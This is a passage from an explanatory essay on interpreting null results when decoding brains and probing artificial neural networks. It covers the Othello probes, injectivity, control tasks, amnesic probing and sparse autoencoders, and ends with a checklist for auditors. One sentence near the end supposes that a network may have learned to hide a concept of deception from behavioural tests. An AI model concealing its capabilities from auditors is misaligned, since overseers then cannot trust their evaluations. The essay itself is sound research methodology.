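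When four in five regions pass a test, passing it is weak evidence of what any one of them does. Meshulam and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision, but they say their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. The recordings support this claim if "serves" means carrying related activity. They do not show that the mouse needs all those systems, and the silencing of motor cortex is a reason to doubt that it does.

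Failing the test doesn't show much either, partly because some regions contributed as few as 20 neurons. Even in visual cortex, no more than about 10% of neurons distinguished left from right stimuli. The researchers suggest that many of the others may have responded to parts of the visual field where no stimulus appeared.

### Information about the stimulus that also informs choice

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior* (2017), Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues propose counting something as part of the neural code only if it carries sensory information that the animal uses to guide its behaviour. They look for the intersection of information about the stimulus and the choice. The comparison of correct and incorrect trials in the 2007 shape experiment followed a similar logic.

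Suppose a mouse sees a grating on the left or right in 200 trials and chooses the correct side in 160. The number of spikes in its neural activity and their timing each indicate the correct side in 160 trials and the wrong side in 40, so a decoder using either one would be 80% accurate.

| The feature indicates | Trials | Mouse correct, by spike count | Mouse correct, by spike timing |
|---|---|---|---|
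| The correct side | 160 | 144 (90%) | 128 (80%) |
| The wrong side | 40 | 16 (40%) | 32 (80%) |

The mouse usually makes a mistake when the spike count is misleading but performs as well as usual when the timing is misleading, so it does not seem to rely on timing. Timing still agrees with the mouse's choice on 136 of the 200 trials (68%), because both depend on the stimulus. A simple correlation with choice would therefore have made timing look useful.

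The informative trials are the 40 on which a feature is wrong. An experiment with only 20 trials would have about four of these, too few to tell the two features apart. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) presents a general measure of this overlap based on information theory, but this measure also has to be estimated from a limited number of trials.

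More trials would not show whether the neurons' spike count influences the mouse's choice or reflects feedback from a choice made elsewhere. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises this problem for monkeys, and *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex* attributes choice signals in areas as early as the primary visual cortex to feedback. One way to check is to silence the local neurons and see which choice signals remain, as *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) did in the visual areas MT and V4. A signal that persists after those neurons stop firing probably comes from elsewhere.

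Panzeri and colleagues therefore want to combine their analysis with interventions on particular features of activity. Ideally, an experimenter would change the spike count without changing the timing, which is easier in an artificial network. Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III*, came closer to this than most studies that silence a whole area. They silenced single columns of the somatosensory cortex in mice that compared vibrations applied to two neighbouring whiskers. The animals' judgements shifted as predicted, which is hard to explain by a general disruption.

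### Four combinations

Zatka-Haas and colleagues found an example of every combination of decoding and silencing results. "Decodable" in the table refers to their imaging data.

| Decodable? | Behaviour affected? | Example | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Side of the stimulus in visual cortex | The animal probably uses the information, especially if the timing and type of error fit. The region's other functions or remote effects could also explain the deficit. |
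| Yes | No | Whether the mouse will move, in primary motor cortex | The mouse can decide to move without this region. The signal may be a by-product, or other areas may carry it or take over. |
| No | Yes | Direction of the turn, in the frontal area | The region probably matters, so the failed decoding does not make it irrelevant. It may supply different information, here about the stimulus, or use a format that the decoder cannot read. |
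| No | No | Direction of the turn, in primary somatosensory cortex | The region probably makes no large, irreplaceable contribution. The information may still be present. |

In the last example, imaging and silencing both gave null results, but primary somatosensory cortex apparently did carry some information about the direction of the turn. When the researchers analysed electrode recordings from the same task, 9 of 308 neurons in that region significantly predicted the direction.

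Failed decoding and a silencing experiment with no effect are stronger evidence against use together than either is alone, because they can miss real use for different reasons. A decoder can miss information in a format it cannot read, but muscimol silences the region whatever the format. A backup elsewhere in the brain can mask the effect of muscimol, but it does not make the region's own signal harder to decode. In an earlier example, a failed decoding lowered the probability of use from 50% to 34%. Suppose that silencing the region then has no effect, and that this would happen 95% of the time if the animal did not use the information there. The probability of use falls to 18% if redundancy, compensation or a weak test would hide real use 40% of the time, but only to 30% if they would hide it 80% of the time.

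## Do artificial networks escape the limits of brain decoding?

An artificial neural network is a program, so researchers can read every number it computes. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit's activation is a number that depends on the activations in the previous layer. Researchers can probe these activations without a scanner or electrodes, so a failed probe might seem to be stronger evidence that a representation is absent than a failed attempt at brain decoding.

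Complete access does not guarantee understanding, though. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for studying brains and artificial networks, give the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone could not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. How to interpret a failed probe depends on which causes of failure complete access removes.

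### Causes that vanish and causes that remain

| Cause of failure | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Differs between trials and regions | Vanishes: the same input gives the same activations |
| Pooled signals | Opposite responses cancel within a voxel | Vanishes, unless researchers average activations before probing |
| The wrong signal | Blood oxygenation may not follow firing | Vanishes: later layers work from the same numbers |
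| Too little data | Participants and animals tire | Mostly vanishes, though examples still need correct labels |
| Individual differences | The same code may lie in different places | Vanishes between copies of one network, but not between networks trained separately |
| Format | Linear decoders miss nonlinear codes | Remains |
| Choice of variable | Neurons may draw other distinctions | Remains |
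| Choice of place | Much of the brain goes unrecorded | Remains in part: every unit is readable, but researchers must choose where to probe |
| Choice of inputs | A few examples stand in for a category | Remains |

Brain researchers repeat a stimulus to average out noise, but repeating an input to a network gives the same activations, apart from rounding. Researchers can instead test the network on an almost unlimited number of new inputs. With 10,000 independent test examples and two equally frequent classes, a probe with a true accuracy of only 52% would give a significant result about 99% of the time. The decoder in the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 60% and 40 test trials, would do so 32% of the time.

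New inputs differ in many ways besides the concept under study, and these differences can obscure the concept much as noise does. But they are systematic, so with enough examples a probe can learn to ignore them, and its sensitivity to codes it can read approaches 1. The likelihood rule then leaves only q, the probability that the representation, if present, is in a format the probe cannot read. Disputes about a well-powered null result in a network are therefore almost entirely about q.

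### Five uses of a probe

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, drew on the experience of neuroscientists to advise researchers who probe artificial networks. They discuss two design choices, the first of which is whether to use a decoder or an encoder. Most probes of artificial networks have been decoders, which predict a feature from the activations and ignore whatever else makes the activations vary. An encoder instead predicts the activations from the feature, and so measures how much of their variance the feature explains.

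The other choice is expressivity, the range of relationships a probe can fit. A linear probe can use only weighted sums, while a small network used as a probe can fit much more complicated relationships and, if expressive enough, can even memorise random labels. As with nonlinear decoders of brain activity, the success of such a probe is little evidence of how a layer represents a feature. But if a flexible probe fails despite ample data, it rules out more formats than a linear probe could, so q is lower and the failure is stronger evidence that the feature is absent.

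Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right probe design depends on the research goal. They describe five goals, and a failed probe means something different under each.

1. **Predictability.** Researchers may want to know whether any relationship at all, however complicated, links the activations to a feature. This calls for a decoder with no limit on expressivity. A failure would count against the presence of the information in any format.
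2. **Comparing sets of features.** An encoder can show whether sounds or grammar, for example, explain more of a layer's activity. A low score means only that a feature explains little variance.
3. **Guiding interventions.** A probe can find activity for researchers to remove or alter. If it fails, they have no target, but the network may still use the feature.
4. **Usability.** Here the aim is to find out whether later parts of the network could easily extract the feature. The decoder should imitate those parts, and a failure is informative only if it does.
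5. **Structure.** Researchers may want to know how a layer arranges its information. The form of the probe is then the hypothesis, and a failed linear probe counts against a linear arrangement.

A linear probe suits the last goal well. Researchers often use it for the fourth too, reasoning that the next layer also computes weighted sums. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that the vast majority of steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not faithfully represent the computation that follows. A single unit may start from a weighted sum, but it then transforms that sum, and later units combine many of the results. Two layers can therefore solve the exclusive-or problem, which no linear probe can. The assumption of a linear readout is also imperfect for brains, because the branches of a single neuron can combine their inputs nonlinearly.

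A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the next layer cannot use the information. They suggest asking how hard a feature is to extract, rather than whether it can be extracted. Voita and Titov introduced a method in 2020 that estimates this difficulty from the complexity of the relationship between the activations and the feature. A feature that is hard to extract at one layer might be easy to extract two layers later.

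### Decoding from the retina

The first of the five goals runs into the problem of the cat and dog photographs, which a decoder could tell apart in the retina. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", and the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes it precise. Suppose a concept c affects an input x, which determines the activations h₁ in one layer, which in turn determine the activations h₂ in the next. Then

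I(c; h₂) ≤ I(c; h₁) ≤ I(c; x),

where I is mutual information. Processing can lose information about the concept or rearrange it, but cannot add any.

If a probe finds a concept in the eighth layer and an equally flexible one finds nothing in the third, the failure in the third layer is a false negative about presence, because the information must have passed through that layer to reach the eighth. Accuracy can still rise from layer to layer if the probe is linear, because the network may rearrange the information into a form that weighted sums can use. Ivanova and colleagues cite one of the first probing studies, in which Alain and Bengio found that object categories became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

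The inequality applies to whole layers. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a separate list of activations for each token in every layer. A step called attention moves information between tokens, so the activations at one token can gain information from other tokens in the previous layer.

The inequality leaves open how much a network loses on the way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that standard language models lose nothing about their text. They proved that, with probability one, no two different prompts produce exactly the same activations at the last token. A function with this property is called injective. If the prompt x can in principle be worked out from the activations h, then

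I(c; h) = I(c; x)

for every concept c.

The proof considers the squared distance between the activations that two different prompts produce. This distance depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the network consists of very smooth functions, the distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, the researchers construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts. Weights drawn at random therefore have no chance of falling in the set where the distance is zero. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move a region with volume into a set without any.

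The theorem has several conditions:

- The model is a transformer of the usual text-generating kind, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are smooth in the required mathematical sense.
- Its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Someone could deliberately break the guarantee, for example by giving two words identical starting activations. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds the weights to a few digits. Nor does it cover transformers for images and music, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave as an open problem.

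Tests on trained models support the theorem. The researchers compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions, which they defined as two sets of activations closer than 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Quantised versions of several models also produced no collisions.

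They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt. It tries candidate tokens for the first position, running the model on each until the activations match, then moves to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The algorithm needs the activations at every token, though the theorem implies that those at the last token would be enough in principle.

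*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers contain non-invertible steps, such as normalisation, so a language model is invertible only if its inputs are restricted, for instance to actual text. This restriction hardly matters for most probing experiments, which use text, but the theorem does not guarantee that a layer preserves every difference that could be introduced artificially into its input.

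Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This seems right for anything the prompt determines. A probe may also fail because the prompt does not reveal a concept, such as whether its author is left-handed, but that failure is due to the text and not the network.

The same result means that the presence of information in the activations is almost no evidence of representation, since it also holds for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. If a prompt contains the product of two very large primes, the activations contain full information about the factors, because the product determines them, even if no network could work them out. The algorithm that recovers prompts also relies on running the whole model repeatedly, which a later layer cannot do. For language models, a null result about a property of the text can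 therefore only concern whether the information is available in some convenient form, or whether the network uses it.

### The Othello network

The best-known failed probe of this kind comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. The training data consisted only of lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without the board or the rules. The network learned to predict a next move, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory alone could not explain this, because another version of the network did nearly as well after training without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

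Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the network seemed likely to keep track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with one hidden layer did very well. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for a different variable. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe succeeded almost perfectly. The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

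| Study | Network | Probe | Variable | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Linear | Black or white | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Linear | Black or white | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Nonlinear | Black or white | 25.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Nonlinear | Black or white | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Linear | Black or white | 25.0% |
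| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Linear | Mine or yours | 0.4% |

The explanation is the exclusive-or problem again. Write m = +1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and t = +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is

colour = m × t.

A network can linearly represent both m (whether a piece is "mine") and t (whose turn it is), but no weighted sum of the two gives their product, the piece's color. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so the two cases cancel when a linear probe for color is trained on all positions together.

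The size of the errors fits this account. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, so about 53% of squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colours of the discs would be wrong about half as often, or 26.5% of the time. The linear probes for black and white did only slightly better. Training them on more games would not have helped much, but a probe trained only on positions with Black to move should have worked.

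"Mine" and "yours" are also more natural terms for the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network in effect plays both sides in turn, and that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. In that study, a linear probe worked even on a network with a single layer. Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of black and white an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

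They also doubt that there is always one correct variable. In their thought experiment, a network computes the gravitational force between two objects and contains a unit whose value is the square of the distance between them. Researchers could call this either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Since the force depends on the squared distance, the second description may suit the network better. A researcher who ran only a linear probe for distance might report a weak result or, for some ranges of distances, a null result.

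The linear probe's null result in 2022 was correct for the labels black and white, and misleading only when taken to apply to the board state in general. Li and colleagues avoided concluding that the network had no representation of the board because their nonlinear probe could decode one and the network played legal moves. In both studies, altering the representation changed the predicted moves, which confirmed that the network used it.

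The list of moves determines the board, so if the injectivity theorem applies to the untrained network, as its standard design suggests, the network's activations contained full information about every disc. The nonlinear probe was still wrong a quarter of the time. If so, its failure was a false negative about whether the information was present, but it was sound evidence that the untrained network had not put the board into a usable form, which is what the researchers needed for their comparison.

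A probe's accuracy also depends on where it reads the network. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy just before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it. That step copies information about earlier moves to the current position.

Some decoding failures in this network remain unexplained. Late in the game, the probe for "mine" and "yours" becomes less accurate, and the network often computes its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes decodable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use a simpler method when few squares are empty, and so may not compute the board perfectly. Alternatively, it may have learned the simpler method because it computes the board poorly at that stage. Here the information may actually be missing in the form they were looking for, even though researchers can read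 every unit.

The Othello case is now several years old, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since tested the wider claim about world models by retraining language models on the same game data. The original network was tiny, but researchers can make the same mistake of inferring absence from failed decoding with a network of any size. They knew the rules of Othello and could guess a better variable to decode, but they may have no such guide for an abstract concept in a large language model.

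### Features that take up little of the activity

A network can also compute a feature reliably while devoting little of its activity to it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks output both features perfectly for lists that were not used in training.

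The researchers examined the last layer before the output. By that layer, the network had already computed both features and only had to read each out with a weighted sum, so the two features had the same role. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

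A linear probe with enough data would find both features there, since the network's own output recovers both. Other common methods would miss the hard one. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps only the directions in which activity varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept the top two directions, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four directions to rise above chance. A researcher who simplified the activations this way before probing could get a null result for a feature that the network computes without error.

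This also weakens the advice to use an encoder to compare sets of features. Ivanova and colleagues wrote that if two sets are equally decodable, the one that explains more variance is probably closer to the true representation. In these experiments, the easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as the other, although both were equally part of what the network computed.

Part of the imbalance arises because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because there are many ways to compute a nonlinear feature, which can spread its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, so a rare concept may be easier to overlook even if the network handles it well.

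Lampinen and colleagues found similar imbalances in transformers and image networks, but difficulty alone did not predict which features would dominate. In one common type of image network, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In some small networks, combining a training technique called dropout with certain optimisers produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

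If brains have similar imbalances, noise would make them more serious. For a feature with two equally frequent values, the share of variance is proportional to the squared distance between its two average patterns. A feature with a tenth of the variance has patterns √10, or about 3.2, times closer together. Suppose that the two features lie in separate directions and that measurement noise is equal in all of them. If the noise limits an ideal linear decoder to 95% accuracy for the easy feature, its accuracy for the hard one is

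Φ(1.645 / √10) ≈ 70%,

where 1.645 is the value at which Φ equals 0.95. With a limited number of trials, a study could easily detect the first feature and miss the second. In an artificial network without noise, a linear probe could decode both perfectly.

Sparse autoencoders may reintroduce the problem in artificial networks. They learn a large set of directions and approximate a network's activations using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a meaningful feature. Lampinen and colleagues warned that training for accurate reconstruction favours features with high variance, so a sparse autoencoder may miss others that matter to the network's computation. The network may therefore compute a concept even if the autoencoder has no direction specific to it.

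*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the concern about variance, though it bears less directly on features that a network is known to compute equally well. It reports that sparse autoencoders explain 99.6% of the variance in the language model GPT-2, but that a few extremely large activations distort this measure. A score near 100% is therefore a poor guarantee that nothing important is missing. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. After they removed the direction with the most variance from the autoencoder's input, 73–99.5% reappeared.

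*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task in which a language model predicts which name comes next in a sentence. The full sparse autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance at the final token, but the fifteen features that seemed to carry information about names explained only 30.7%. The rest of the activity might or might not also concern names. The sparse format itself may hide a concept, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). In that paper's simplified mathematical model, reasoning tends to occur together with a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The autoencoder can capture the cue with one feature and spread the rest of the reasoning signal over many small ones, so no single feature tracks reasoning.

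In principle, a format can be much harder to read than any of these. Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result is encrypted too. Such a system could use a concept at every step while a probe without the key found nothing, however much data it had. Complete access to a system's activity therefore does not by itself put any limit on q.

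Such computation is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues think such constraints may push both brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. That is a reason to set q well below 1 for an ordinary network, but it doesn't provide a measured value. Researchers could estimate q better by training networks to compute a known feature and counting how often a given probe misses it.

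## What must be shown before a failed probe counts as evidence of absence?

A language model's activations usually retain everything in the prompt, so a claim of absence is mostly about whether the information is in a convenient form or whether the model uses it. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 separated presence from use in networks, mostly by studying probes that succeeded. Researchers still rely on the controls these experiments introduced, but the controls need some adapting before they can support a claim of absence.

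### Information that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary examples, in which tense varied. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, a task on which chance accuracy was 50%. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the past-tense networks and 82.9% accurate on the comparison networks. They repeated the test with other types of network and with singular and plural subjects and objects. Accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points in any of the twelve comparisons.

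Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the same type of network started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy was still above chance and still hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

A parser had sorted the sentences by tense, but its labels matched existing ones only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial task avoided this problem. Networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on smaller networks, which performed the task equally well but had less room for irrelevant information.

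Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Under the likelihood rule, a failure can change belief more than a success does, but the difference may be small. Suppose that unused information is present 90% of the time, that the probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that q, the chance that the information is in a format the probe cannot read, is 30%. If the initial belief that the network uses the information is 50%, a success raises it to 52% and a failure lowers it to 46%. The failure has little effect because, in a network that keeps almost all information, a failed probe is about equally surprising whether or not the network uses the information.

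### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself from its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The researchers defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

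Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on an early language model called ELMo. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% accurate on random ones, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real labels.

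Control tasks protect against false positives, but they can also help explain a failure. A probe that learns random labels for thousands of words evidently has enough capacity and training data to learn a complicated rule from that layer. If the same probe failed on parts of speech, the probe's inadequacy would be a less likely explanation. But restricting a probe to make it more selective also makes its failures less informative.

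Control tasks can also change the interpretation of a drop in accuracy between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Individual words may be harder to identify from the second layer, so the lower accuracy need not mean that this layer represents parts of speech less well.

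*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks, mainly to check successes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents them as a baseline for high probe accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for earlier positions, so a probe could have done well using position alone. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels within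 each position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes tested this way did better than their controls. A similar comparison would help with failures too, because a concept that varies with position or word choice can hide a null result as easily as it can produce a false success.

### Removing what a probe has found

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe has decoded, researchers can remove that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property, with a matrix of weights W, and then replaced each set of activations h with a projection Ph chosen so that

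W P h = 0.

The projection removes the information that probe used to predict the label. The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) later repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. One of these, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about a property while disturbing the rest of the representation as little as possible. The table shows BERT's accuracy in predicting words after each removal. Its accuracy was about 94% without any removal.

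| Property | Linear probe (commonest label) | Property removed, 2020 | Random removal, 2020 | Property removed with LEACE, 2025 | Random removal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% | 87% | 94% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 12% | 56% | 71% | 94% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Name of a person, place etc. | 94% (86%) | 83% | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |
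| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but apparently not used. A linear probe could find them, yet removing them from BERT's last layer did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's importance did not correlate with how well the probe decoded it (p = 0.87). This null result is based on only six properties, so it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

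The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did in the tests in the table. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it less, to 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts a hidden word from context.

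The 2025 study corrected the size of the positive findings. The original method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, which would damage almost any computation. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With LEACE, targeted removal consistently did more harm, but erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by only 7 points instead of 87. The researchers lacked the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries, so nobody has run the same check on the findings that a property was not used. They also counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite the older removal method without mentioning either of the newer methods they tested.

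Elazar and colleagues also make a claim of absence, writing that if a probe performs at random, "the information cannot be used by the model, to begin with". Their own experiments count against this claim for linear probes. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, a linear probe of that layer would have failed, but probes of later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The later layers had presumably rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces, although some of it could have come from special marker tokens that the researchers had left unchanged.

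When the researchers hid the word, removing part-of-speech information around layer 3 did some of the greatest damage to BERT's predictions. Yet probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Probe accuracy alone might have led someone to conclude that parts of speech did not matter much in the early layers, where BERT apparently depended on them.

### Harding's criteria

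Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as conditions that many philosophers accept and that researchers can test, not as a complete definition.

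On her account, activations carry information about a property if researchers can find a successful probe for it. One failed probe cannot refute this, because another might succeed. The mathematics has the same asymmetry. If Z is the property, h the activations, H(Z) the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and L the probe's average prediction loss, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

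For two equally frequent labels, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations must contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. A probe that can only guess has a loss of one bit, so the lower bound is zero bits, which always holds.

Harding tests whether a network uses information about a property by reducing that information and leaving everything else as it was. If the network then does worse, it was using the information. If performance doesn't drop, the researchers may have removed the information in a form that a probe reads but the network does not. Harding therefore asks that an intervention work against every probe that might plausibly resemble the network's own readout. Researchers can approximate this by training a sample of such probes. Performance may also stay the same because other parts of the network compensate for the loss, as other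 brain areas can when one is silenced.

Researchers usually score a probe against the truth, so a network that misrepresents something can appear not to represent it at all. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher could test this explanation by shifting the activations towards "noun" and checking whether the judgement improves. But someone who probed only words like "waltzes" might find that the probe was usually wrong and conclude that BERT did not represent parts of speech. To avoid this mistake, researchers can also train the probe to predict what the network's answers imply about each case, and compare that score with the score against the truth.

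*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of items. When the network gives a wrong answer, saying that it misrepresented two different items as the same helps to explain the error. An error by a network with no representation of sameness would need some other explanation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only how she makes one journey. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because accuracy alone does not explain success. A driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

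The objection about tasks is the more important one for null results, because a network may still use information in one task even if removing it does not affect another. Researchers who have tested only one task should limit their claim to it. To claim that a network lacks a concept altogether, an auditor has to test a range of tasks for which the concept would be useful.

### Checks before claiming absence

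Researchers should say whether they mean that the concept is not linearly available in a certain layer, not present at all, or not used. This prevents a narrow result from supporting a broad conclusion, though it doesn't rule out faults in the experiment. He and colleagues recommend that studies also specify whether they are about what a system does, the algorithm it follows, or the parts that carry it out. For example, a cash register could add using decimal or binary numerals, so a failed search for decimal digits would not show that it cannot add.

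**Before probing, researchers should test behaviour that requires the variable.** A network that reliably behaves this way almost certainly represents the variable in some form. The Othello network's legal moves were evidence of this kind. The main alternative explanation is that the network has memorised the answers, so the test needs unfamiliar cases. *Representation in large language models* describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a language model 60 colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, which made the pairs unfamiliar but preserved the relations between colours, the score was 36%.

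If a probe for those relations had failed on that model, the fault would more likely have been in the probe. Failure on the behavioural test would have made absence more plausible, but such a failure can have other causes. The network may have failed to parse the question, or it may have the concept but not apply it to that task. If the concept is deception, the network may even have learned not to show it.

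**The probe should be tested on networks that have the concept.** Researchers can plant the concept by training copies of a network on a task that requires it, confirm from their behaviour that they have learned it, and apply exactly the same probing procedure to them. If the probe succeeds, mislabelled examples, too little data and programming errors are unlikely to explain its failure elsewhere. Researchers can also test similar networks without the concept to measure how often the procedure gives a false positive. Ravichander and colleagues planted a simple property of this sort when they inserted the random *c* into their strings, although they used it to study what networks retain.

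The controls must resemble the case of interest. A network trained intensively on one concept may develop a prominent linear code for it, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found that rare features tend to take up less of a network's activity. Controls should therefore include concepts that networks learned from a few examples mixed in with other material, at different stages of training.

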